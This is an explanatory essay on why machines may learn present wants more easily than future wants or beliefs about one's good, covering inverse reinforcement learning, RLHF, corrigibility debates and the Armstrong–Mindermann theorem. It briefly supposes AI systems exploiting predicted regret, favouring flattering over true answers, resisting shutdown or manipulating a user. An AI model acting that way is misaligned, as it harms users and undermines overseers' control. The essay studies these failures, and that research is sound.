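# Why machines learn what people want now more easily than what they will want or what they think is good for them

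## Four things a machine might learn about what a person wants

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a machine works out what to aim for from people's choices, their answers to questions and their ratings of its work. The alternative is for a programmer to write the aim down in full, which is hard for anything more complicated than a board game. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or in line with what people value.

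"What a person wants" can mean what she wants now, what she will want later, or what she thinks is good for her. A machine that learns one of these well may serve another badly. A machine might also learn something more general that underlies all three, namely how people reason from their goals to their actions. Some researchers hold that present wants are the easiest of these to learn. To assess that claim, we need to define each target clearly and specify what "easiest" means.

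### One evening and four targets

A woman is watching a series on a streaming service at 11 pm on a weeknight. An episode ends and she wants another. At 7 am she will be tired and wish she had gone to bed. If a friend asked her over lunch, she would say that sleep is good for her and that she gets too little of it. Her evenings also follow a pattern in which she plans at dinner to stop at 11 but then carries on. The service's software chooses what to show her when an episode ends, and its designers could aim it at any of four targets.

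Her *present want* is what she is now disposed to choose or pursue. At 11 pm, that is the next episode. A present want can also take longer than a click to satisfy. If she is searching for a film whose title she has forgotten, finding it is a present want too. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* calls learning such immediate aims the narrow approach, in contrast with learning a person's values well enough to judge long-term and unfamiliar outcomes for her.

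Her *future want* is what she will be disposed to choose or pursue at a particular later time. At 7 am tomorrow, she would set an automatic switch-off for the coming night if given the chance. At 11 pm tomorrow, she will probably want another episode again. These two wants conflict, so a designer who promises to serve her future wants needs to specify which ones. Software can act on her 7 am wish about the night before only by predicting it the previous evening, because by 7 am the night is over.

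Her *belief about her own good* is her judgement of what makes her life go well, whether or not she acts on it. She still holds this belief at 11 pm, while pressing play. It could be false, for example if she needed very little sleep.

A *model of rational behaviour* is a general account of how people turn goals and beliefs into actions, including their characteristic errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one for people whose plans give way as temptation comes near. It uses hyperbolic discounting, a rule from psychology under which a reward that lies a time *d* away counts for only a fraction of its full value:

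$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

The constant *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay. As an invented example, suppose an episode is worth 3 to her when she watches it, a rested morning is worth 10 at 7 am, and *k* is 0.5 per hour. At 6 pm the episode is five hours off and counts for 3/3.5, or about 0.86, while the morning is thirteen hours off and counts for 10/7.5, or about 1.33, so she plans to sleep. At 11 pm the episode counts for its full 3 and the morning, now eight hours off, counts for 10/5, or 2, so she presses play. Her choice changes because the delays have shortened, even though the 3 and the 10 have stayed the same.

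Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner who share this curve. A naive planner assumes at 6 pm that she will weigh things at 11 pm as she does now, so she starts the series after dinner and is surprised by the switch. A sophisticated planner foresees the switch and leaves the tablet in another room. The two may value episodes and sleep identically. Evans and colleagues' full description of a person has five parts: her beliefs about the world, the value she puts on each outcome, the kind of planner she is, how steeply she discounts the future, and how much random noise there is in her choices.

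Software can use a model of rational behaviour to infer what the viewer is trying to do from what she does, and then act on that inference. The model is not itself a want that software can satisfy, because nobody wants it in the way that the viewer wants an episode.

### How machines learn from choices and ratings

A *policy* describes what an agent would do in every situation. The viewer's policy would cover 11 pm on a Tuesday, 11 pm with an early flight the next day, and 11 pm on an evening when the series is dull. A *reward function* gives situations or actions numerical scores, like the 3 and the 10 above, that represent what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply the reward function, and the machine uses trial and error to find a policy that collects a lot of reward.

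Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, from behaviour to reward. Ng and Russell, who set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for the reward function it optimised. Applied to the viewer, the method takes a record of her nights, searches for a reward function that would make them the best choice available, and treats that function as her goal. Many reward functions usually pass this test, so Ng and Russell added criteria for choosing among them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe inverse reinforcement learning as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour.

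People do not act optimally every night, and most later work allows for lapses. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual assumption, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes a choice *c* rises with the exponential of its expected value to her:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

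When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. If she plays another episode on eight nights out of ten, the odds are four to one, and with β set to 1 the formula puts the value of the episode ln 4, or about 1.39 units, above that of going to bed. It treats her two early nights as noise. The discounting model could explain the same ten nights differently: she values rest more than television but gives in eight times. Evans and colleagues give the example of a man who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict his smoking very well and still miss what he values.

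Learning from human ratings uses judgements that people are asked to make, rather than a record of how they live. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system produces two or more outputs, a person marks the one she prefers, and engineers train a program called a reward model to predict such marks. They then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The mathematics is often the Boltzmann formula again, applied to ratings instead of choices. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, mentions variants such as direct preference optimisation, which learns directly from the comparisons, and Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to generate the training feedback.

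What a rating measures depends on what the viewer is asked and when. She might compare two closing screens, one that rolls straight into the next episode and one that suggests stopping. At 11 pm, her answer reflects what she wants then. At 7 am, the same question would show how she sees the night in retrospect, and asking which screen is better for her would show what she believes is good for her. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) finds that training relies heavily on real-time judgements of single responses, which is close to the 11 pm version. Recommendation systems often favour present wants too. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many papers on these systems treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one she finds most rewarding.

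| Target | Observation that bears on it most directly | In the example | What the observation leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present want | Clicks and other choices as they happen | She lets the next episode play | Whether she would stand by the choice |
| Future want | Later choices | At 7 am she sets a switch-off | Which later moment should count |
| Belief about her own good | Answers to questions | She says she needs more sleep | Whether other wording would change the answer |
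| Model of rational behaviour | Behaviour across many tasks | She overruns at bedtime, with tax forms and with packing | Which errors are hers and which are everyone's |

### Gabriel's list

Writers on alignment have long named different targets as though they were the same. The philosopher Iason Gabriel collected some examples: Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of the purpose "which we really desire", the Asilomar AI Principles referred to human values, and a 2018 research agenda referred to the user's intentions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six possible goals for a machine that serves one person, reaching each new goal by finding a fault in the previous one.

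A machine could follow a person's *instructions*, but if she tells it to keep playing, it plays until morning. King Midas had the same trouble with his wish. If the machine followed her *expressed intentions*, it would stop when she fell asleep, as she meant it to. But intentions can rest on bad information, and a fast machine must often act when nobody has formed any. Gabriel next considers *revealed preferences*, the preferences her behaviour shows. But people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or steep discounting, and people who have had little may learn to want little. He therefore turns to *informed preferences*, what she would want if she were rational and informed. She could still have self-destructive ends, so he considers her *interests*, what is objectively best for her. Serving one person's interests can wrong somebody else, so the list ends with *values*,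 where the machine does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

Present wants are closest to revealed preferences, and they overlap with instructions and intentions whenever she asks for something in the moment. Gabriel's list has no entry for future wants because it doesn't separate wants by time. Her 7 am wish looks like an informed preference because she now knows how the short night feels, but her choice at 11 pm tomorrow will be another revealed preference, no better informed than the last.

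People's beliefs about their own good are easy to confuse with their interests. Gabriel defines interests objectively and grants that science cannot observe them directly, but researchers can collect data on what people believe makes their lives go well, along with evidence about what actually does. These beliefs are therefore evidence about interests. A designer may also try to do without these beliefs. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes judging AI advice by its outcomes where they can be observed, so a medical recommendation counts as good if it produces health, whatever the patient thought of it at the time.

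The model of rational behaviour is missing from the list for a different reason. It is a tool for getting from one entry to another. Moving from revealed to informed preferences requires what Gabriel calls a corrective lens, which must include some account of which choices were mistakes.

The meaning of "preference" varies across this literature. An economist may use it to mean only a pattern in someone's purchases. In *Human-Compatible AI*, an interview in Noema, it covers a prediction of which whole life a person would prefer, which is much broader than what the viewer wants now.

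### What "easier" can mean

Most simply, "more easily" means that more data exist about what people want now. A streaming service logs every button press by every customer at almost no cost, but it learns what a customer thinks at 7 am about the night before only if somebody asks. Gabriel considers it an advantage of revealed preferences that they rely on data the machine can access.

More data of the same kind may not settle the matter, however. A target is *identifiable* from some kind of evidence if an unlimited supply of that evidence would rule out every answer but one. Ten more years of 11 pm button presses would show how often the viewer presses play, but they might never distinguish a woman who prefers television from one who prefers sleep and discounts the future steeply, because both would press the same buttons. Another kind of evidence, such as whether she sets an automatic switch-off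 in the morning, could distinguish them within a day.

The targets also differ in how soon a wrong guess can be detected. If the software predicts that she will play the next episode, it can check within seconds. To check a prediction of regret, it must wait eight hours and ask her. It can check a guess about her belief as soon as she replies, but only against what she says. Errors in a model of rational behaviour may stay hidden until she meets a situation unlike those in the record, such as an evening with a new baby in the house.

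Finally, a target may be easier to learn because it is stable. Her wish for another episode can vanish within the hour, while her opinion that sleep is good for her may last for decades. Großmann separates the problem of changing targets from that of finding out what people want, and adds that an AI system can cause the change. For example, a year of autoplaying episodes might alter how late she likes to stay up. A reader's comment on *What is ambitious value learning?*, an introductory essay, extends the difficulty to how values form, observing that anyone with different life experiences would end up with different values.

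A target can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Her viewing log holds few traces of her opinion about sleep, which hardly changes from year to year, but hundreds of traces of her taste for tonight's series, which may be gone by spring. Großmann also separates both problems from the moral question of what the target ought to be, since being easy to learn doesn't make a target the right one.

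### Representing a target and pursuing it

A system *represents* a target if it contains enough information for one to work out the target. It *pursues* the target if its actions tend to bring the target about. Suppose the streaming software predicts the viewer's 7 am regret almost perfectly, but engineers have trained it to choose the screens that increase minutes watched. It might then use its forecast of her regret to keep her up, for example by putting the best cliffhanger at 10:55, just before she would have reached for the remote. The software would score well on a test of how accurately it predicts her regret, but looking at what it shows her at 11 pm would reveal that it does not act to prevent that regret.

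*What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), part of an introductory series on alignment, explains the mechanism using a simplified chatbot with three components: one proposes text, a second predicts how the user will respond, and a third, the critic, scores each proposal. Engineers train the critic on human ratings alone. The predicting component may well be able to forecast what the user would like if she knew all the consequences. But training does not reward the critic for using that forecast, because whether she will like the text as it stands is simpler and predicts her ratings better. The essay makes the same argument about honesty. A critic could favour text that matches what the system itself holds to be true or text that matches what the user believes, and the second kind earns higher ratings wherever the user is mistaken.

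The essay acknowledges that this is a toy example, since today's language models have no separate critic of this sort and are first trained on a great deal of human writing. A similar gap may still appear in them. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives ChatGPT as an example. The page alleges that ChatGPT has talked people with psychosis out of taking their medication, though it seems to understand that they should take it and sleep regularly. The page gives no count of cases, so the example illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common it is.

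*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it. But it also notes that current systems learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty from human text very early, before engineers train them to pursue anything in particular, and it suggests that this order may affect what they end up pursuing. If so, the step from representing a target to pursuing it could be smaller in a language model than in the chatbot whose critic starts from scratch.

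## The argument that present wants are the easiest to learn, and its critics

Much of the argument that present wants are the easiest to learn comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote the Arbital essay on narrow and ambitious value learning. A narrow learner, in his sense, works out a person's immediate goals, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It helps with those goals and leaves her larger plans to her. An ambitious learner would know her preferences well enough to keep pursuing her goals after her death. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation that people would want.

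### Why the narrow target looks easier

One of Christiano's reasons is that the ambitious target depends on questions people haven't settled for themselves. They are inconsistent about how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and about which activities they want to pursue and which they only enjoy in the moment. The woman deciding at 11 pm whether to watch another episode faces this second question. Christiano doubts that a person always wants one definite thing in such cases, and if they don't, no amount of data will reveal one.

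The ambitious target also covers situations nobody has faced. A machine planning for the distant future would need a way to decide how many people there should be, which creatures matter and what to do with technologies that don't exist yet. According to *What is narrow value learning?*, an essay in a series on value learning, people have not yet developed criteria for judging such situations. Christiano thinks even unlimited computing power might not solve the problem, for reasons he gives in discussing the "easy goal inference problem".

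A narrow learner can avoid both difficulties. It doesn't have to settle conflicting intuitions, because Christiano asks only that it do as well as the person would and make changes she would reliably recognise as improvements. If her circumstances change, it can collect new examples and ask her again.

However, "narrow" has two meanings here. Christiano means that the aim is immediate. *What is narrow value learning?* uses the word for systems that behave well in a limited range of situations, and it treats narrowness as a matter of degree. A system that learns which food someone likes is near one end of the scale, and a system that finds her life goals and helps her achieve them is near the other. The two meanings do not always apply to the same wants. Predicting which shoe size an adult will buy next spring is an easy, narrow problem about a future want. Working out what a patient wants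 from her doctor just after a bad diagnosis concerns a present want, but she may be torn, and the situation is new to her. Christiano's two reasons therefore show that settled and familiar wants are easy to learn, and they favour present wants only if those are more often settled and familiar than the alternatives.

### How far to extrapolate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a very ambitious target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known, and Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting *volition*. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends the idea to everyone. A machine would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther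 together and were more the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that agree.

Yudkowsky gives three measures of how hard it is to extrapolate a person's wishes. *Distance* is how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred's actual decision is at zero distance, and his wish for box B is very close. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that no one can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. When spread and muddle are too high, the machine is supposed to leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess.

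A present choice has the least distance but not always the least spread. Yudkowsky mentions someone who is unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person, so his extrapolated wish is definite even though his present want is not. Extrapolation can also increase the spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect hundreds of other decisions.

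Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought this use of "volition" had little to do with the ordinary one. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he takes a person's volition to be roughly what that person chooses. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man he hates, and the machine ignores the decision because a less hateful Fred would reject it. Goertzel replaces the killing with a marriage. The machine finds that a wiser Fred would reject his decision to marry Susie, and most people would be wary of a machine that overruled them in this way. Goertzel adds that an inconsistent person could develop into many different future selves, depending on what happens to him and on small, sometimes chaotic changes in his mind. A designer could average these selves, but different ways of averaging might give different answers about whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

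Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition, starts from the goals and beliefs that people hold now. The machine looks for a single set of goals and beliefs, *G*, that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and similar on average to the sets *G*₁ to *G*ₙ held by *n* people. One way to write this is as a weighted sum:

$$G^{*}=\arg\max_{G}\left[w_1\,\text{consistency}(G)+w_2\,\text{compactness}(G)+w_3\,\text{evidence}(G)+\frac{w_4}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{similarity}(G,G_i)\right]$$

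Goertzel leaves open the weights, the kind of average, and the measures of compactness and evidence, and he expects people to argue about them, so his proposal doesn't have a unique answer either. Its advantage is that it starts from goals and beliefs people actually hold, whereas nobody can interview a future Fred. He thought programmers could already build a prototype in 2010, using simple software agents with explicit goals.

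Goertzel also offers some experimental evidence. When a reasoning program called PLN repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time, it sometimes ended up far from the original set, even though a consistent set lay close by. He gives no count of cases and acknowledges that repairing beliefs is not the same as extrapolating a person's wishes, but the result is an example of how small improvements can add up to a large change.

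Extrapolation may also reduce agreement between people. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* claims that people's minds differ less when they think about near, concrete matters than about remote, abstract ones, so agreement becomes harder to find the further a machine extrapolates. If that is right, present wants have an extra advantage for a machine that serves many people. One suggestion in the discussion is to find the coherent volition first and extrapolate it afterwards.

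### Christiano's defences of the narrow target

Christiano grants that an easy target might not be good enough, because machines will eventually make much better long-term plans than people do, and people will want to use those plans. He still thinks narrow learning can do more than it first appears to, and he gives three arguments.

He begins with instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving other goals. Whatever someone ultimately values, she probably wants to stay in control of the AI systems she uses, acquire resources and understand the world better. A machine could pursue these goals ingeniously without knowing what she will eventually do with the results. It would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", but not a view on questions such as how many people there should be.

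A narrow learner could also help people work out their own long-term values. Suppose someone spends a month deciding whether to leave her job, and miscounts her savings in the first week. A machine can correct the sum without knowing whether she should leave, because the error keeps her from doing what she is trying to do at that moment. Such corrections could improve a long deliberation, and designers could then define a good outcome as one she would judge good at the end of it.

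Christiano calls his remaining argument bootstrapping. With AI assistants helping at each step, people may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans of their own. In that case, assistants that serve only short-term goals might be enough.

These arguments rely heavily on the machine's users. Christiano acknowledges elsewhere that systems built around short-term preferences have only as much foresight as their users. He thinks users don't have to match their machines, as long as they can evaluate in a few days a decision that a machine makes in seconds. They could get help from other AI systems or delegate the evaluation to experts they trust. But a user who never notices that a decision matters won't spend days evaluating it.

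### How accurate the learner has to be

A machine may not need a very accurate model of present wants. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls an AI system *corrigible* if it helps its users find and correct its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He argues that even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, and that they don't want it to lie to them. Suppose a system chooses actions by predicting how its user would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" If it is considering an action because the action would manipulate her, it should be able to predict that she would object. Christiano thinks judging whether someone is being misled is fairly easy compared with devising the deception.

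He also expects errors to shrink. A system with a roughly correct model of what its users want can predict that they would like the model to be more accurate, so it has a reason to accept correction. A system that instead pursues its own slightly wrong copy of their long-term values has a reason to stop them from changing that copy. Christiano likens the first case to walking along the bottom of a ravine and the second to walking along a balance beam.

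This argument is about tolerance for error. If it is right, machines might be able to learn a useful approximation of what people want now, even if learning exactly what they want were as hard as learning anything else.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano was judging "easy" by human standards. A program trained to predict approval might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but with a slightly wrong definition of utility, and then take an irreversible action that scores well under that definition. Christiano thinks that predicting people would approve of such an action would be an objectively bad, almost comical mistake. He accepts that the dispute depends on whether the mistake looks so obvious only because humans are predicting other humans. He also says his argument mostly applies to situations like those in training, and leaves the predictor's reliability elsewhere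 as a separate problem. That is a serious limitation, because a system that searches hard for highly rated actions may well find some unlike anything in its training.

### Following instructions

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that developers would find it easier to build a machine that follows instructions than one that shares human values. His ideal machine would act like a good employee who repeats an unfamiliar request back to her boss to check that she has understood it. Even if she is certain that he needs a holiday, she doesn't clear his diary without asking. Such a machine has to learn what people mean by what they say, which is a smaller task than learning what they want. Herd estimated that language models already understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, though he cited no measurement.

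A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) still thought that instruction-following was easier than full value alignment, but he was less confident about how easy it was. One problem he describes is that a machine whose main goal is to carry out the last instruction has a reason to prevent the next one. A machine told to fetch coffee will fail if someone changes its goal on the way to the kitchen. Developers could make it value the next instruction instead, but then it has a reason to avoid being shut down, since a machine that is off can't receive instructions. Herd's provisional answer, which he admits feels like a clumsy hack, is a ranked list: shut down when told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the current one. The problem means that serving a person's present instruction safely requires some provision for what she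 may say later.

The other problems are less about learning. The machine has to identify whose instructions count and resist *jailbreaking*, in which users find wording that gets round its restrictions. The people in charge may give foolish or malicious orders. Developers also train current models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. These goals can conflict, and a system that remembers and reasons about its goals may resolve the conflicts unpredictably. Herd thinks a rival proposal by Max Harms, which makes corrigibility the system's only goal, avoids this last problem and the trouble with the coffee, but he doubts developers will adopt it.

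*Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) challenges the idea that instructions are much simpler than values. Any instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous. The machine can ask for clarification, but the reply will contain new ambiguities, so at some point the machine must use its own judgement. It must also weigh instructions against each other, such as making a program both fast and easy to maintain, and notice when a request would have terrible consequences by the speaker's own standards. The essay argues that to do all this reliably, the machine would need something close to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

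In a reply, Herd agrees that long-term intent is largely incoherent because people have few long-term intentions. He means only that the machine should follow instructions as the speaker intended them. That seems a fair answer for ordinary requests, since assistants and shop workers interpret instructions every day without a complete theory of their employers' values. The objection is stronger when a machine can carry out an instruction in ways the speaker never imagined, because her intention then doesn't settle many of the machine's choices.

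### Hubinger's condition and Wei Dai's three demands

Even if present wants are a good target, training still has to produce a system that pursues them. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger (2019) looks for a property that is easy to train and verify, and that would make any competent model safe. One candidate is having a goal that points to the user's short-term preferences. Christiano's argument suggests that a model with such a goal will try to improve the pointer, as long as it starts out good enough.

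Hubinger notes that this requires that it be "not that hard" for training to find a model that has a notion of the user's short-term preferences, as opposed to her long-term ones, and will correct that notion in response to feedback. An agent that reasons by probabilities would not normally want to change its prior, the beliefs it starts with, but Hubinger answers that it can have a *pre-prior*, a belief about whose prior to trust. Suppose an assistant starts out 90% sure that its user wants short emails, while she gives this only a 20% chance. If its pre-prior is that she knows her own preferences better, it will adopt her 20%. Hubinger expects training to favour pre-priors because they also help agents correct their own biases.

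This argument makes the willingness to correct more plausible, but it doesn't explain why training would find a model that has separated short-term from long-term preferences. Wei Dai, a regular participant in online discussions of alignment, raised this point in a comment on Hubinger's post and asked for three things.

He wanted a definition of "short-term preferences". He guessed from Christiano's earlier writing that they included things like gaining resources and staying in control, but people can be badly wrong about what counts as a resource or as control. He also asked how a model could learn only the short-term preferences, or learn both kinds and tell them apart, preferably in a way that people could verify. Behaviour alone may not distinguish the two kinds, as with the viewer's button presses. A model trained on the bank statements of someone who saves every month could aim at larger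 savings or at retirement at fifty, and its predictions could all be correct in either case.

Finally, Wei Dai asked why serving people's own understanding of their short-term preferences would be good enough to avoid catastrophe. Other AI systems might be far better than any human at working out which short-term steps lead to long-term success, and a system limited to its user's understanding could lose to them. Elsewhere under the same post, Hubinger said he had no definition of this kind of corrigibility that he was happy with, and didn't think one existed yet.

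### What "short-term preferences" means

Christiano later explained that by "short-term preferences" he meant the user's preferences *on reflection* about what should happen in the near future, including what the machine should do next, rather than her current opinion. In chess, the neural network in DeepMind's AlphaZero can propose a move straight away, but the program can also search through thousands of continuations before choosing. Christiano's target resembles the move chosen after the search, which is still only the next move but reflects much more thought.

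He had good reason to choose this, because people often can't tell whether they are in control, and a machine that satisfied only their current opinion could leave them feeling in control while they lost it. Suppose a bakery owner lets an AI agent manage the business's finances and tells it, "Keep me in control." The agent finds a cheap loan, but one clause lets the lender replace her as manager if sales fall for six months. She has skimmed a summary and feels fully in control. An agent serving her current opinion would sign, but one serving her preference on reflection would predict that she would object if she understood the clause, and would show it to her. As with the diamond in box B, one fact changes the answer.

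Now suppose the agent persuades her to let it choose her suppliers. After reflection, she might say that she had delegated a task, as owners do, or that she had lost control, because the agent picked the argument most likely to work on her. To decide between these views, the agent would need to know what she regards as fair persuasion, and she may never have thought about that. More facts about suppliers won't help. Narrow learning was supposed to avoid unsettled questions like this one, which is even harder if the agent's behaviour can change her answer.

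Another difficulty arises if the owner presses the off button halfway through a payment and the agent predicts that, on reflection, she would want the payment to go through. Wei Dai pointed out that such an agent might resist a person's physical attempt to shut it down, which corrigibility in its original sense was meant to rule out. Christiano replied that corrigibility and satisfying short-term preferences on reflection are different properties. He said designers might want to enforce corrigibility for robustness, even where the person would prefer otherwise on reflection.

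Short-term preferences also depend on long-term values. A reader asked whether a machine serving short-term preferences would give people sweets, since they like the taste and avoid them only because of later effects. Christiano answered that people rank near-term events partly by their consequences, including distant ones. The baker's preference about today's loan therefore depends on what she hopes the bakery will become. The machine can often ask her about the loan directly, which is easier than working out her whole life plan, but predicting what she would say after careful thought may require knowing some of that plan.

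Wei Dai concluded that even if corrigibility is easy to learn, the machine must also learn how the person would want to reflect, and must start from an accurate model of the right person. Christiano agreed that the machine still has to be trying to do the right thing, and thought this was the most likely point of failure.

### Which premises could be tested

Several steps in the argument that present wants are the easiest to learn are empirical. Christiano expected people to gather a great deal of evidence about corrigibility long before machines become more capable than humans.

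| Premise | A possible test | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People are more consistent about immediate aims than about remote ones | Ask the same people about both, twice, with different wording | Answers about immediate aims change as often |
| Machines can easily predict when a user would object to being misled | Collect predictions about proposed actions, then explain the actions fully and ask the users | Accuracy falls as the deceptions become more skilful |
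| Training can find a model that separates short-term from long-term preferences | Train on cases where the two agree, then test on cases where they conflict | Models trained on the same data pursue different aims |
| Small errors shrink | Give models different wrong starting guesses and let users correct them | Some models keep the error or discourage correction |
| Serving immediate aims is good enough | Give people narrow assistants for a year and compare their progress with that of people who have other assistants | Users get what they ask for but later regret where it led |

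A good result in any of these tests would be most informative about machines and situations like the ones tested. Yudkowsky worries that a system that seems corrigible while less capable than people could behave very differently once it is more capable, and no experiment on weaker systems could fully rule that out.

Evidence alone cannot settle all of the disagreement. Researchers could measure how often the baker changes her mind after an hour with a lawyer, a week alone or a long conversation with an AI adviser. But if her answer about whether she was still in control depended on which of these she had done, a designer could not tell from the measurements which answer the machine should follow.

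## What can be proved about inferring wants from behaviour

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning showed that the method has a basic problem, because useless reward functions, called *degenerate*, can fit a person's behaviour. A reward function that gives everything a score of zero always fits, since no action is a mistake if nothing is worth more than anything else. If the person has one best action in each situation, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for everything else also explains all she does.

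Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but the preference for wide margins comes from the designer, not from the person's behaviour. For the woman who keeps watching her series at 11 pm, the method would favour reward functions that rate television much higher than sleep, whether or not she sees it that way.

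### A complete table of behaviour

Ng and Russell let their machine assume that the person made no mistakes. Christiano removes that assumption but gives the machine unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The viewer's table would cover every night of her life, including nights that never happen, and every answer she would give to a friend's questions over lunch. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation of what she wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem".

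Christiano thinks this problem is wide open, even for an imaginary person making simple decisions in a toy world. To do better than the person, a machine has to depart from what she would do, so it has to identify which of her actions were mistakes. Making the model more accurate, which is the usual way to improve it, doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate model of the viewer would predict exactly when she presses play, mistakes included.

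Christiano doubts that describing people's mistakes is any easier than describing all of their behaviour. Most models treat mistakes as random noise added to rational choice, but human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. He thinks a principled answer to what the brain is optimising would probably be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone was looking for. Cognitive science might also show that the question was badly defined.

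He makes an exception for narrow domains. People driving from one place to another behave roughly rationally, so a simple model of error is good enough. The same approach probably won't work for designing a city or running a company, because those decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by her reward function *R* and her *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and lapses, so it is a model of rational behaviour for one person. The machine already knows her policy π perfectly. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy if together they produce it:

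$$p(R)=\pi$$

By the theorem, for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. To prove this, choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. The viewer's nights are compatible with a love of television, a love of sleep or a desire unrelated to either.

A machine's *regret* is the gap between the best result it could have achieved for someone and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on work by Everitt and colleagues, show that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

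Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They then give three degenerate pairs that are all very simple:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |
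| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

The three degenerate pairs are simple because a programmer can write each one by adding a few lines to the shortest program for the policy. No compatible pair can have a program much shorter than that one, since running the pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy. All three are therefore close to the minimum length for a compatible pair.

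Simplicity also fails to separate the right answer from its opposite. If the machine had found the viewer's true planner and reward function, we could reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses the signs back before it plans. The behaviour would be identical and the program barely longer, but the new reward function would describe everything she wants as something she wants to avoid.

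Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A true account would have to include each bias and its size. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument. A machine therefore needs information that a person's policy doesn't contain to separate her wants from her mistakes.

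The theorem about simplicity depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and every other pair has extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They also consider other measures of simplicity, but counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the three pairs in the table, but a programmer could still combine degenerate pairs, using one in half of all situations and another in the rest.

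### One habit and three explanations

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose the viewer chooses another episode (A) over going to bed (B) on 88% of nights. The odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. Under the Boltzmann rule, these log-odds equal her rationality β multiplied by the difference in value:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\beta\,[V(A)-V(B)]\approx 2$$

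Many pairs of numbers multiply to 2. To compare three of them, suppose we measure value in dollars and the service may start charging $1 for each extra episode.

| Rationality β | Value of A minus B | Predicted chance of A | Best advice | Chance of A at $1 | Best advice at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | Watch | 73% | Watch |
| 4 | 0.5 | 88% | Watch | 12% | Go to bed |
| −1 | −2 | 88% | Go to bed | 73% | Go to bed |

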